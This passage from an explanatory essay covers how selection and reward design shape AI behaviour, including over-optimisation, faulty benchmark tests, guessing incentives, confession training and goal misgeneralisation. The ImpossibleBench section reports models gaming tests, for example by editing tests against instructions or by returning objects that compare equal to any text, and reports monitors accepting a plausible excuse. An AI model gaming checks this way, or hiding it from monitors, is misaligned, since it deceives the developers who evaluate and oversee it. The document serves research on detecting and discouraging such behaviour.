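Comparing two candidates who both score 100 shows why. One has a quality of 2 and an error of 98, and the other has a quality of 0 and an error of 100. If the probability of an error $x$ falls off as $1/x^4$, an error of 98 is only about 8% more likely than one of 100, so the score is hardly any evidence that a candidate has the higher quality. If errors are normal with variance 3, an error of 98 is more than $10^{28}$ times as likely, and the score is overwhelming evidence. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when large errors become rare fast enough, as normal ones do, the survivors' quality grows without limit as the bar rises, provided that quality has no upper limit.

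To test whether real graders have such errors, Kwa and colleagues had reward models score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. But sampling provides little evidence about texts outside the sample. The proof for light tails also assumes that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice.

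Strictness can also determine which goal survives. In another invented example, half of a population of agents has the intended goal, and their scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half has a proxy goal, and their scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, because their tricks usually fail but sometimes work very well. With a passing score of 0, 69% of the first half and 50% of the second survive, so 58% of the survivors have the intended goal. With the same agents and scoring but a passing score of 3, 0.6% and 6.7% survive, and only about 9% of the survivors have the intended goal. When a proxy goal leads to more variable scores than the intended one, a high enough passing score will favour the proxy.

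### A bar without a competition

Selection does not have to rank candidates by fitness. Novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm, ignores fitness and favours new behaviour. It works well for robots in an enclosed maze, but when the robots can leave, it keeps finding new and pointless ways for them to wander outside. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley therefore proposed minimal criteria novelty search, in which a robot must meet a basic requirement, such as staying inside the maze, before its novelty counts.

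Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, dropped the novelty score and kept only the minimal criterion, the standard a creature must meet to reproduce. In their simulated world, Chromaria, each creature is a coloured shape steered by a neural network that reads 100 colour sensors and a compass. It starts on top of its parent and has to find and "plant" itself in a place where the ground's colours match its body's closely enough. Its body then becomes part of the ground, adding colours that later creatures can match. Creatures that pass join a queue of up to 100 parents and take turns to reproduce, so one that matches perfectly has no more offspring than one that barely passes.

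The researchers ran this world 50 times from the same ancestor, changing only how close the match had to be. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. To measure variety, they sorted the creatures' bodies into 216 bins by their shares of red, green and blue. They also counted how many separate clusters of neighbouring bins the parents occupied at any one time.

| Match required | Runs | Bins filled over a run | Clusters at one time | Share of creatures that planted successfully |
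|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 | Rose |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 | Rose |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 | Rose |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.16 | Fell to zero |

Under the strict bar, the creatures stayed close to their magenta and blue ancestor, and the world hardly changed over hundreds of thousands of reproductions. Yet the share of creatures that passed rose over time, as it did under the other two bars. Soros and colleagues conclude that a bar can be very strict even when many candidates pass. This one was strict because it allowed only a narrow range of bodies and behaviours.

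With no bar, every creature had offspring whatever it did. The creatures soon planted less and less and eventually stopped trying, although any attempt would have succeeded. Many began crashing into walls. In the Price equation's terms, planting no longer covaried with fitness, so nothing opposed mutations that damaged the ability to plant. The landscape also stopped changing, because only planted bodies stay on the ground.

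The result about colours is partly built in, because a rule about matching colours restricts colours directly. A strict bar may also just slow evolution down, and Soros and colleagues say that longer runs might make up for it. The runs with a bar also cancelled any attempt to plant during a creature's first 25 time steps, while the runs without one did not. That difference is unlikely to explain why planting vanished in all ten runs without a bar. These results come from one simulated world, so they don't show that 75% would suit any other.

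The number of filled bins is also a poor guide to what the creatures were doing. It was 216 both in the forgiving runs, where behaviour was most varied, and in the runs where planting died out. Creatures of many different colours may share the goal of reaching matching ground, while two creatures that look alike may get there in different ways. Under the 87.5% bar, some creatures changed direction according to the colours they sensed. Others ignored colour, moved in a smooth arc and planted once they faced a certain way. Both methods pass as long as matching ground lies in that direction. Counting colours or passes would not distinguish them, but repainting the ground would, since the colour-followers would look for the new match and the others would plant where they always had.

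### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to apply truncation selection to a language model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not change the model. The model writes $n$ answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for $n = 10$, 2.51 for $n = 100$ and 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$.

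Picking winners also moves the answers away from what the model would usually write. The KL divergence between the winning answers and the model's ordinary ones is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or about 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 for the same three values of $n$. The expected top score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, and KL grows roughly as $\log n$, so the gain in score is roughly proportional to the square root of KL. For this reason researchers often plot results against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

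Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as selection gets stricter. Asking people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its scores gold. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

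As $n$ grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They call the decline over-optimisation. For best-of-$n$, the average gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. They chose this formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. To take invented values, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gold score is then 0.83 at $n = 10$, peaks at 1.0 near $n = 150$, and is back down to 0.66 at $n = 60{,}000$.

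Results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than that of "A sponge". The gold model was therefore an imperfect judge too, and the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from that model, not from human judgment.

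The two coefficients can be read as reflecting two kinds of error. Random error in the proxy reduces the gain, as in the table of truncation selection above, and this affects $\alpha$. It can't make the gold score fall, because tighter selection would still improve quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of $\beta$, to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as much longer ones. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

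Reinforcement learning against the same proxies gave a similar curve with a slower decline, $R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. This method needed a far larger KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so KL can't be used to compare how strict different methods are. A language model with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but surprisingly, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

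### Limiting how far selection goes

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for diverging from its starting version. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting version, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. This suggests that the penalty weakens selection without making it more accurate.

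Kwa and colleagues showed that it may not even do that if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model produces text with a reward of about $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Training can raise the average reward by 10 by making the model produce such text with probability $10/t$. For $t = 1{,}000$, that means one answer in a hundred and a KL of about 0.15. For $t = 100{,}000$, it means one answer in ten thousand and a KL of only 0.0024. More extreme errors can therefore be exploited with less KL, and a penalty on KL hardly prevents this. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find such a solution, and it is impossible if the reward has an upper limit. They also searched directly for text that one reward model would overrate. Making 1% of answers the best text they found would have required a KL of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the danger was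 remote for that reward model.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly. Suppose developers split the training into $k$ rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and before each new round they collect judgments of the model's current answers and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues' formula then predicts a final gold score $\beta d \log k$ higher than a single round would give. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. The fresh comparisons also do not change the loss from random error.

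Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Correcting for length, a suspected cause, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

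Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL that training may use, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, then

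$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ follows from counting the answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any others. On average, $2pM$ of these are relevant to the question. No method can do better than picking the best relevant answer, whose expected advantage grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of relevant answers.

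Under the bound, the useful degree of strictness depends on how much information the evaluator has. Stricter selection can still improve the answers if $K$ is smaller than $\log(1+2pM)$. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no further information to select on. Adding data also has steeply diminishing returns, since raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range of $M$, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 questions, they generated 8,192 answers, and they found the $n$ with the highest average gold score. The peak followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the fits explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. The law describes the peak but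 not the fall beyond it, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human judges or by training a language model.

### A bar nobody clears

Most work on over-optimisation concerns graded scores, which always put some answer on top. A pass-or-fail check may leave nothing to choose between. In the group-relative training used for DeepSeek-R1, a question on which all attempts pass or all fail contributes nothing to the update. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, a group of 8 attempts contains both passes and failures with probability

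$$1 - s^8 - (1-s)^8$$

| Success rate | Groups with both passes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

At a success rate of 1%, only about 77 of every 1,000 groups give the model anything to learn from. Larger groups help, but each question needs 69 attempts before half of the groups contain a success. The strictest possible bar, one that no attempt clears, selects no more than having no bar, because every candidate gets the same score. In evolution, mutation continues anyway, and Chromaria without a bar shows what can result. In language model training, that question contributes nothing to the parameter update.

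The table is symmetrical, so a model learns as rarely from a question it nearly always gets right as from one it nearly always gets wrong. As training succeeds, a fixed set of questions therefore passes through the useful range of difficulty and becomes too easy. Developers who want a steady signal have to keep supplying harder questions, which in effect replaces a fixed standard with one that rises as the model improves.

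Rare successes also carry more weight. If one answer in a group of 8 passes, it gets a standardised score of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four pass, each passing answer gets +1 and each failing answer gets −1. A lucky answer to a hard question can thus push the model more than twice as hard as a correct answer to an easier one. The score is the same however the answer passed, so a few wrong verdicts matter most on the hardest questions.

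Evolutionary algorithms run into the same problem when the score is all or nothing, as it was for Nolfi and Floreano's predators when they faced champion prey from the start. One solution is to use opponents that improve gradually. Another is to give partial credit, such as a score for how close the predator came. Partial credit restores differences for selection to act on, but closeness is only a proxy for capture, so selection may produce predators that follow their prey without ever catching it.

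## Tests that pass wrong answers, fail right ones or cannot be met

A test that no honest attempt can pass can still select between candidates if some of them pass it without doing the task. An evaluator gives a false pass when it accepts work that its designers would have rejected, and a false fail when it rejects work they would have accepted. GenProg's empty list was a false pass. An example of a false fail would be giving a correct sorting program a score of zero because its function is named `sort` and the test looks for `sort_list`.

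Suppose a checking program passes a share $a$ of wrong answers and fails a share $f$ of right ones, both at random. A right answer then earns $1-f$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the advantage of being right is

$$(1-f) - a$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, the advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, so selection still favours right answers, only more slowly.

When an evaluator's errors follow a pattern that a system can learn, false passes favour a disposition to find out what the evaluator checks and supply only that. False fails can favour a similar disposition. If the test requires the name `sort_list` but the instructions never mention it, only candidates that guess what the test's author wanted, or remember the name from somewhere, will pass.

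Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, write that developers have to manage whether a checking program runs reliably, specifies the task adequately and is safe from tampering. They also point out that every update changes the answers a model produces next, so an error in the feedback can affect later training.

### When gaming pays

Suppose one agent works honestly and passes 40% of its tasks, while another games the tests, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs, and passes 90%. A monitor inspects the work that passes and scores any gaming it catches as zero. If it catches a share $c$ of the gaming, the gaming agent averages $0.9(1-c)$. This falls below the honest agent's 0.4 only when $c$ exceeds $1 - 0.4/0.9$, about 56%. A monitor that catches half the gaming still leaves the gaming agent ahead, with 0.45 against 0.40.

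More generally, let $h$ be the honest pass rate, $g$ the pass rate from gaming, and $-k$ the score for gaming that the monitor catches. Honesty wins if the catch rate exceeds

$$c^* = \frac{1 - h/g}{1+k}$$

With $g$ at 90%, the monitor has to catch the following shares:

| Honest pass rate | Catch rate needed, caught gaming scores 0 | Catch rate needed, caught gaming scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 6% |
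| 40% | 56% | 28% |
| 10% | 89% | 44% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

Harder tasks therefore need better monitors. In the bottom row, where no honest solution exists, gaming earns more reward on average than an honest attempt at any catch rate below 100%, unless getting caught is penalized more than failing.

That bottom row matters for ordinary tasks too, because an agent can switch methods. If it works honestly and games the tests only when its honest attempt has failed, it averages $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9(1-c)$, which is 45.4% even if the monitor catches nine gamed passes in ten. Every task that the agent can't solve is in effect an impossible task for it, so it loses nothing by trying a trick. It does need to know that it has failed, which it can easily find out if it can run the tests.

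The catch rate also changes under selection. Say half of the gaming agents use a method that the monitor catches 95% of the time, and the other half use one that it catches 20% of the time. The average catch rate is 57.5%, just above the break-even point for an honest pass rate of 40%. But the agents using the second method score 0.72, so they spread, and the average falls towards 20%.

A penalty for getting caught helps in all of these cases, but it makes the monitor's mistakes more harmful. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest passes and each flagged pass scores −1, the honest agent's average score drops from 0.40 to 0.32.

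### Tests that contradict the instructions

Detecting this kind of behaviour is usually laborious, because somebody has to read the code and decide whether it is a solution or a trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that can only be passed by a trick. The tasks are adapted from LiveCodeBench, a set of short self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs and feature requests from real software projects. A language model altered the tests so that they conflicted with the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected result, so that a function which should return 2 had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it.

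For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the known correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and removed any task where either solution passed. They gave the models access to the tests and up to ten submissions, with feedback on failures. They also told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Models cheated much less on the short problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on the one-off version. More capable models tended to cheat more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the models that have replaced them.

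Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 also found ways to pass the tests without editing them. GPT-5 once wrapped a value in an object that compared as equal to any text, so it passed two tests that required different texts. Another method was to count the tests' calls to a function and return a different result on the second call.

How much a model cheated depended heavily on its instructions. On the conflicting version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest wording and 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Performance on the original, solvable problems did not differ significantly between the wordings. If GPT-5 had a goal of passing tests regardless of instructions, the stricter wording would not have reduced its cheating so much,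 so on the short problems it seems more accurate to say that GPT-5 had a habit of treating the tests as the real request. But on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under similarly strict instructions, and a looser wording raised that only to 66%.

Zhong and colleagues also let models submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also hurt performance on the solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, as one would expect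 if some models cheat only after an honest attempt has failed.

Finally, two Claude models read the transcripts of passing runs and looked for cheating. They caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In the invented example, a monitor must catch more than 56% of gaming to make it the worse strategy, so Sonnet 4 would fall short and Opus 4 would barely suffice. On the impossible tasks themselves, neither would be enough without a penalty for getting caught. Some missed cases came with a plausible excuse. One model was supposed to replace outdated option names in a database tool, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The model complied and cited backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

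In a real software project, the tests may be better evidence of what the maintainers want than a few lines of description, so a programmer who finds the two in conflict might reasonably go with the tests. This does not excuse a model that has clear instructions to stop. But it could help explain why models follow the tests, if the tasks they learn from often have tests that demand more than the instructions do.

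### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI has audited two widely used sets of coding tasks and found many faulty tests in both. The first, SWE-bench Verified, was already a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. A model receives a problem's description and the code from before the fix, but does not see the tests.

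OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed at once.
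- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra functions. One description mentioned a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages apply to problems that were hard for o3, and easier problems would presumably have fewer faults. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. The best models had reached 80.9% by then, so faulty problems could account for a large part of their remaining failures.

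Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every model it probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Because the tests failed some correct solutions, part of the benchmark measured memory instead of programming skill, and a model could score higher by having seen the answers.

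OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 27.4%, and a separate review by software engineers put it at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

By that time the best pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agent review left 531 tasks unflagged, so even a model that solved all of those must have passed about 56 tasks that the review had flagged as broken. Tests that accept incomplete work explain only part of this, since the review found them in 4.1% of tasks, or about 30. Some of the other flagged tasks may have been passable with luck, and models may also have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. According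 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The audits are better at finding false fails than false passes. The first covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it would rarely have included a test that passed bad work. In the second, the engineers reported tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share the agents reported, which suggests that such tests are easy to miss.

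Both sets are used to evaluate models, so the audits are not direct evidence about training tasks. But a developer who turns software projects into training tasks in the same way should expect similar faults, and is unlikely to have six engineers check each task. If the tests for a training task reject every correct solution, only attempts that game the tests can pass. The model learns nothing from the task while every attempt fails, but once an attempt passes, group-relative training reinforces the gaming especially strongly because passes are rare.

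### Guessing and abstaining

When a model doesn't know an answer, the scoring rule determines whether selection favours guessing or admitting that it doesn't know.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under right-or-wrong marking, guessing scores slightly better on average than abstaining, because a random date is right about once in 365 times and "I don't know" always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer with invented details.

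Suppose two models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses and scores 70 on average, while the other abstains and scores 60. If the number of offspring were proportional to these scores, the guessers would grow from half of the population to 99% in 30 generations.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects

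$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The guessing model in the example would now score 70 − 90 = −20, and the abstaining one would still score 60.

A threshold of zero is the same as ordinary marking. Stating the threshold matters because a model can then adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess the number that determines the best policy.

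Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, −3 and 0, the scores from the example. Group-relative training standardises its rewards, so both sets of scores would produce identical updates. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

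False fails also distort this rule. If the checker randomly rejects 10% of right answers, a model that is right with probability $p$ passes with probability $0.9p$. With the 3-point penalty, answering then has a better expected score than withholding only when $p$ is above 0.83, so a model trained this way would learn to withhold answers it was 80% sure of.

Kalai and colleagues' argument assumes that developers train or choose models for their benchmark scores. They say that a model makes up facts even when it has only learned to imitate text, so marking is not the only cause. If 20% of the birthdays in that text occur just once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The marking then gives developers no incentive to remove the habit in later training. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few tests for invented facts will help much while the main benchmarks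 keep rewarding guesses.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A threshold only separates answers that are worth giving from those that aren't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and rewarded it with

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and claiming certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. For any probability $p$, the best confidence to state is $p$ itself, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

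Not every scoring rule encourages both correct answers and accurate confidence. A model rewarded only for calibration could learn to give an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero, which is perfectly calibrated. Adding a reward for correctness does not prevent this if a logarithmic score replaces the squared term. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct then scores 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, even when the model states its confidence accurately. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so selection would favour it.

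Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
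| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers in both settings, as it would if the model always claimed to be certain. Nothing in its reward discouraged this. Asking this model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of only 0.09 even without such reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

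Calibration was much worse outside the training questions. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. A second model, trained separately to predict whether the first was right, did nearly as well on the training task, with an error of 0.07, but it costs more to train and run.

The stated confidence also depends on the checker, because the reward trains a model to estimate the chance that its answer will pass. A coding agent that had found a way to game its tests would maximise this reward by reporting 100% confidence.

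### Rewards for owning up

Another approach is to ask the model afterwards whether it cheated, and to reward the report separately from the work. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After GPT-5-Thinking answered, they asked it for a "confession", an account of how well it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer.

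The reward for honesty must be separate from the reward for the test. Suppose a model has gamed a test and earned 1 point, and that a judge catches 30% of false denials. If confessing forfeited the point, an honest confession would be worth 0 and a denial 0.7 on average, so training would teach the model to deny. With separate rewards, the model keeps its point either way, and a confession earns another point while a denial earns 0.7 on average. Confessing then earns more even with a weak judge, as long as the judge recognises true confessions.

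Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations it had not met in training, including some that invited it to hack its reward or make up facts. When it had misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved its honesty. The method assumes that admitting a fault is easier than inventing a lie the judge will believe. Their evidence for this is strongest for flagrant misbehaviour. A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, and one that believed it had only been asked to pass the tests may see nothing to confess.

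Rewarding confessions also does not change the incentive to game the tests, since the gamed answer keeps its reward. A developer might want to cancel that reward when the model confesses, but then the model would again lose points by confessing and score higher by denying. Using confessions only after training, to warn users or discard bad answers, avoids this problem, unless the developer also prefers to release whichever model confesses least.

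## How selected goals carry over to new situations

The Price equation implies that selection cannot favor one goal over another if both lead to the same score in every training situation. The two goals may lead to different behavior when the situation changes, so other factors must determine which one the system follows. In simple game-playing agents, the main factor is how easily the training method learns each goal, though luck also plays a part. In language models, earlier training and the prompt's description of the training task also matter.

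### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for touching a coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

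This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its designers did not intend. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of jumps would have fallen into the first unfamiliar pit, which is a failure of ability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loophole in a fitness formula, such as the one that gave Krcah's pole-shaped creatures very high scores, because the CoinRun agents were scored by a correct formula and did badly on it as soon as the coin moved.

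The scores alone make the failure look milder than it was. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. But a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, since coins often lie in the path of anything that heads right. The agent's extra 3.6 points may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

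Langosco and colleagues distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one with no goal by comparing two explanations of its path. In the first, the system is an agent heading for some location. In the second, it is a device that follows a fixed rule for each type of square it faces. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the system still earns little reward, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on paths they had generated for the purpose on a small grid. For a walker that went to where the target used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, which means the path was about eight million times as probable under the first. For a walker that mostly wandered, the figures were 72 and 69, so the fixed rule fitted better. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so in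 CoinRun they relied on watching what the agents did.

### Why the agent ran right

Goals that score equally may not be equally easy to learn. Suppose a network rates each possible move by adding two signals, one for "this leads right" and one for "this leads to the coin", each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. In training the two signals always agree, but the rightward one is three times as strong. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so the rightward weight grows three times as fast. Each signal contributes its strength times its weight to the rating, so the rightward signal contributes nine times as much as the other. If the coin is then moved to the left, the network still goes right, although the reward never favoured going right over reaching the coin.

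Real networks are not this simple, but Langosco and colleagues expect something similar. They think a network will tend to learn a proxy when the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent signs of progress. One of their other games illustrates the second case. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of its time trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

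"Run to the end" could mean heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agents reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "keep going right" describes them better. However, the part of the system that PPO trains to predict reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. The same reward had produced different proxies in two parts of one system, and the original test could not have distinguished them.

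Chance also affects which goal an agent carries over to a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* examined over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that they had learned to detect the target through one of the image's colour channels. The choice of channel appeared to be arbitrary, so the first agent's behaviour may not reflect a general preference for colour over shape. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference, and some preferences appeared in only about one agent in 500. Tests on one trained system may therefore reveal little about the goals of the next one, even if the developer changes nothing.

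### What a few separating cases buy

The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in almost everything except where the coin was, so the agents learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles but could not learn that the coin mattered. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 0% to 20% of the levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and larger shares reduced this failure further.

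Two per cent sounds like very little, but it changes the selection criterion from one that cannot separate the goals to one that can. Take the 55.5% of coins that a random rightward player picks up by accident. An agent that only runs right then misses the coin in 44.5% of the levels with random coins. The following figures come from applying the earlier arithmetic for coding agents to a population in which half of the agents seek the coin and half run right:

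| Levels with a random coin | Coins that a right-running agent misses | Generations until 99% seek the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Never |
| 2% | 0.9% | About 510 |
| 20% | 8.9% | About 50 |

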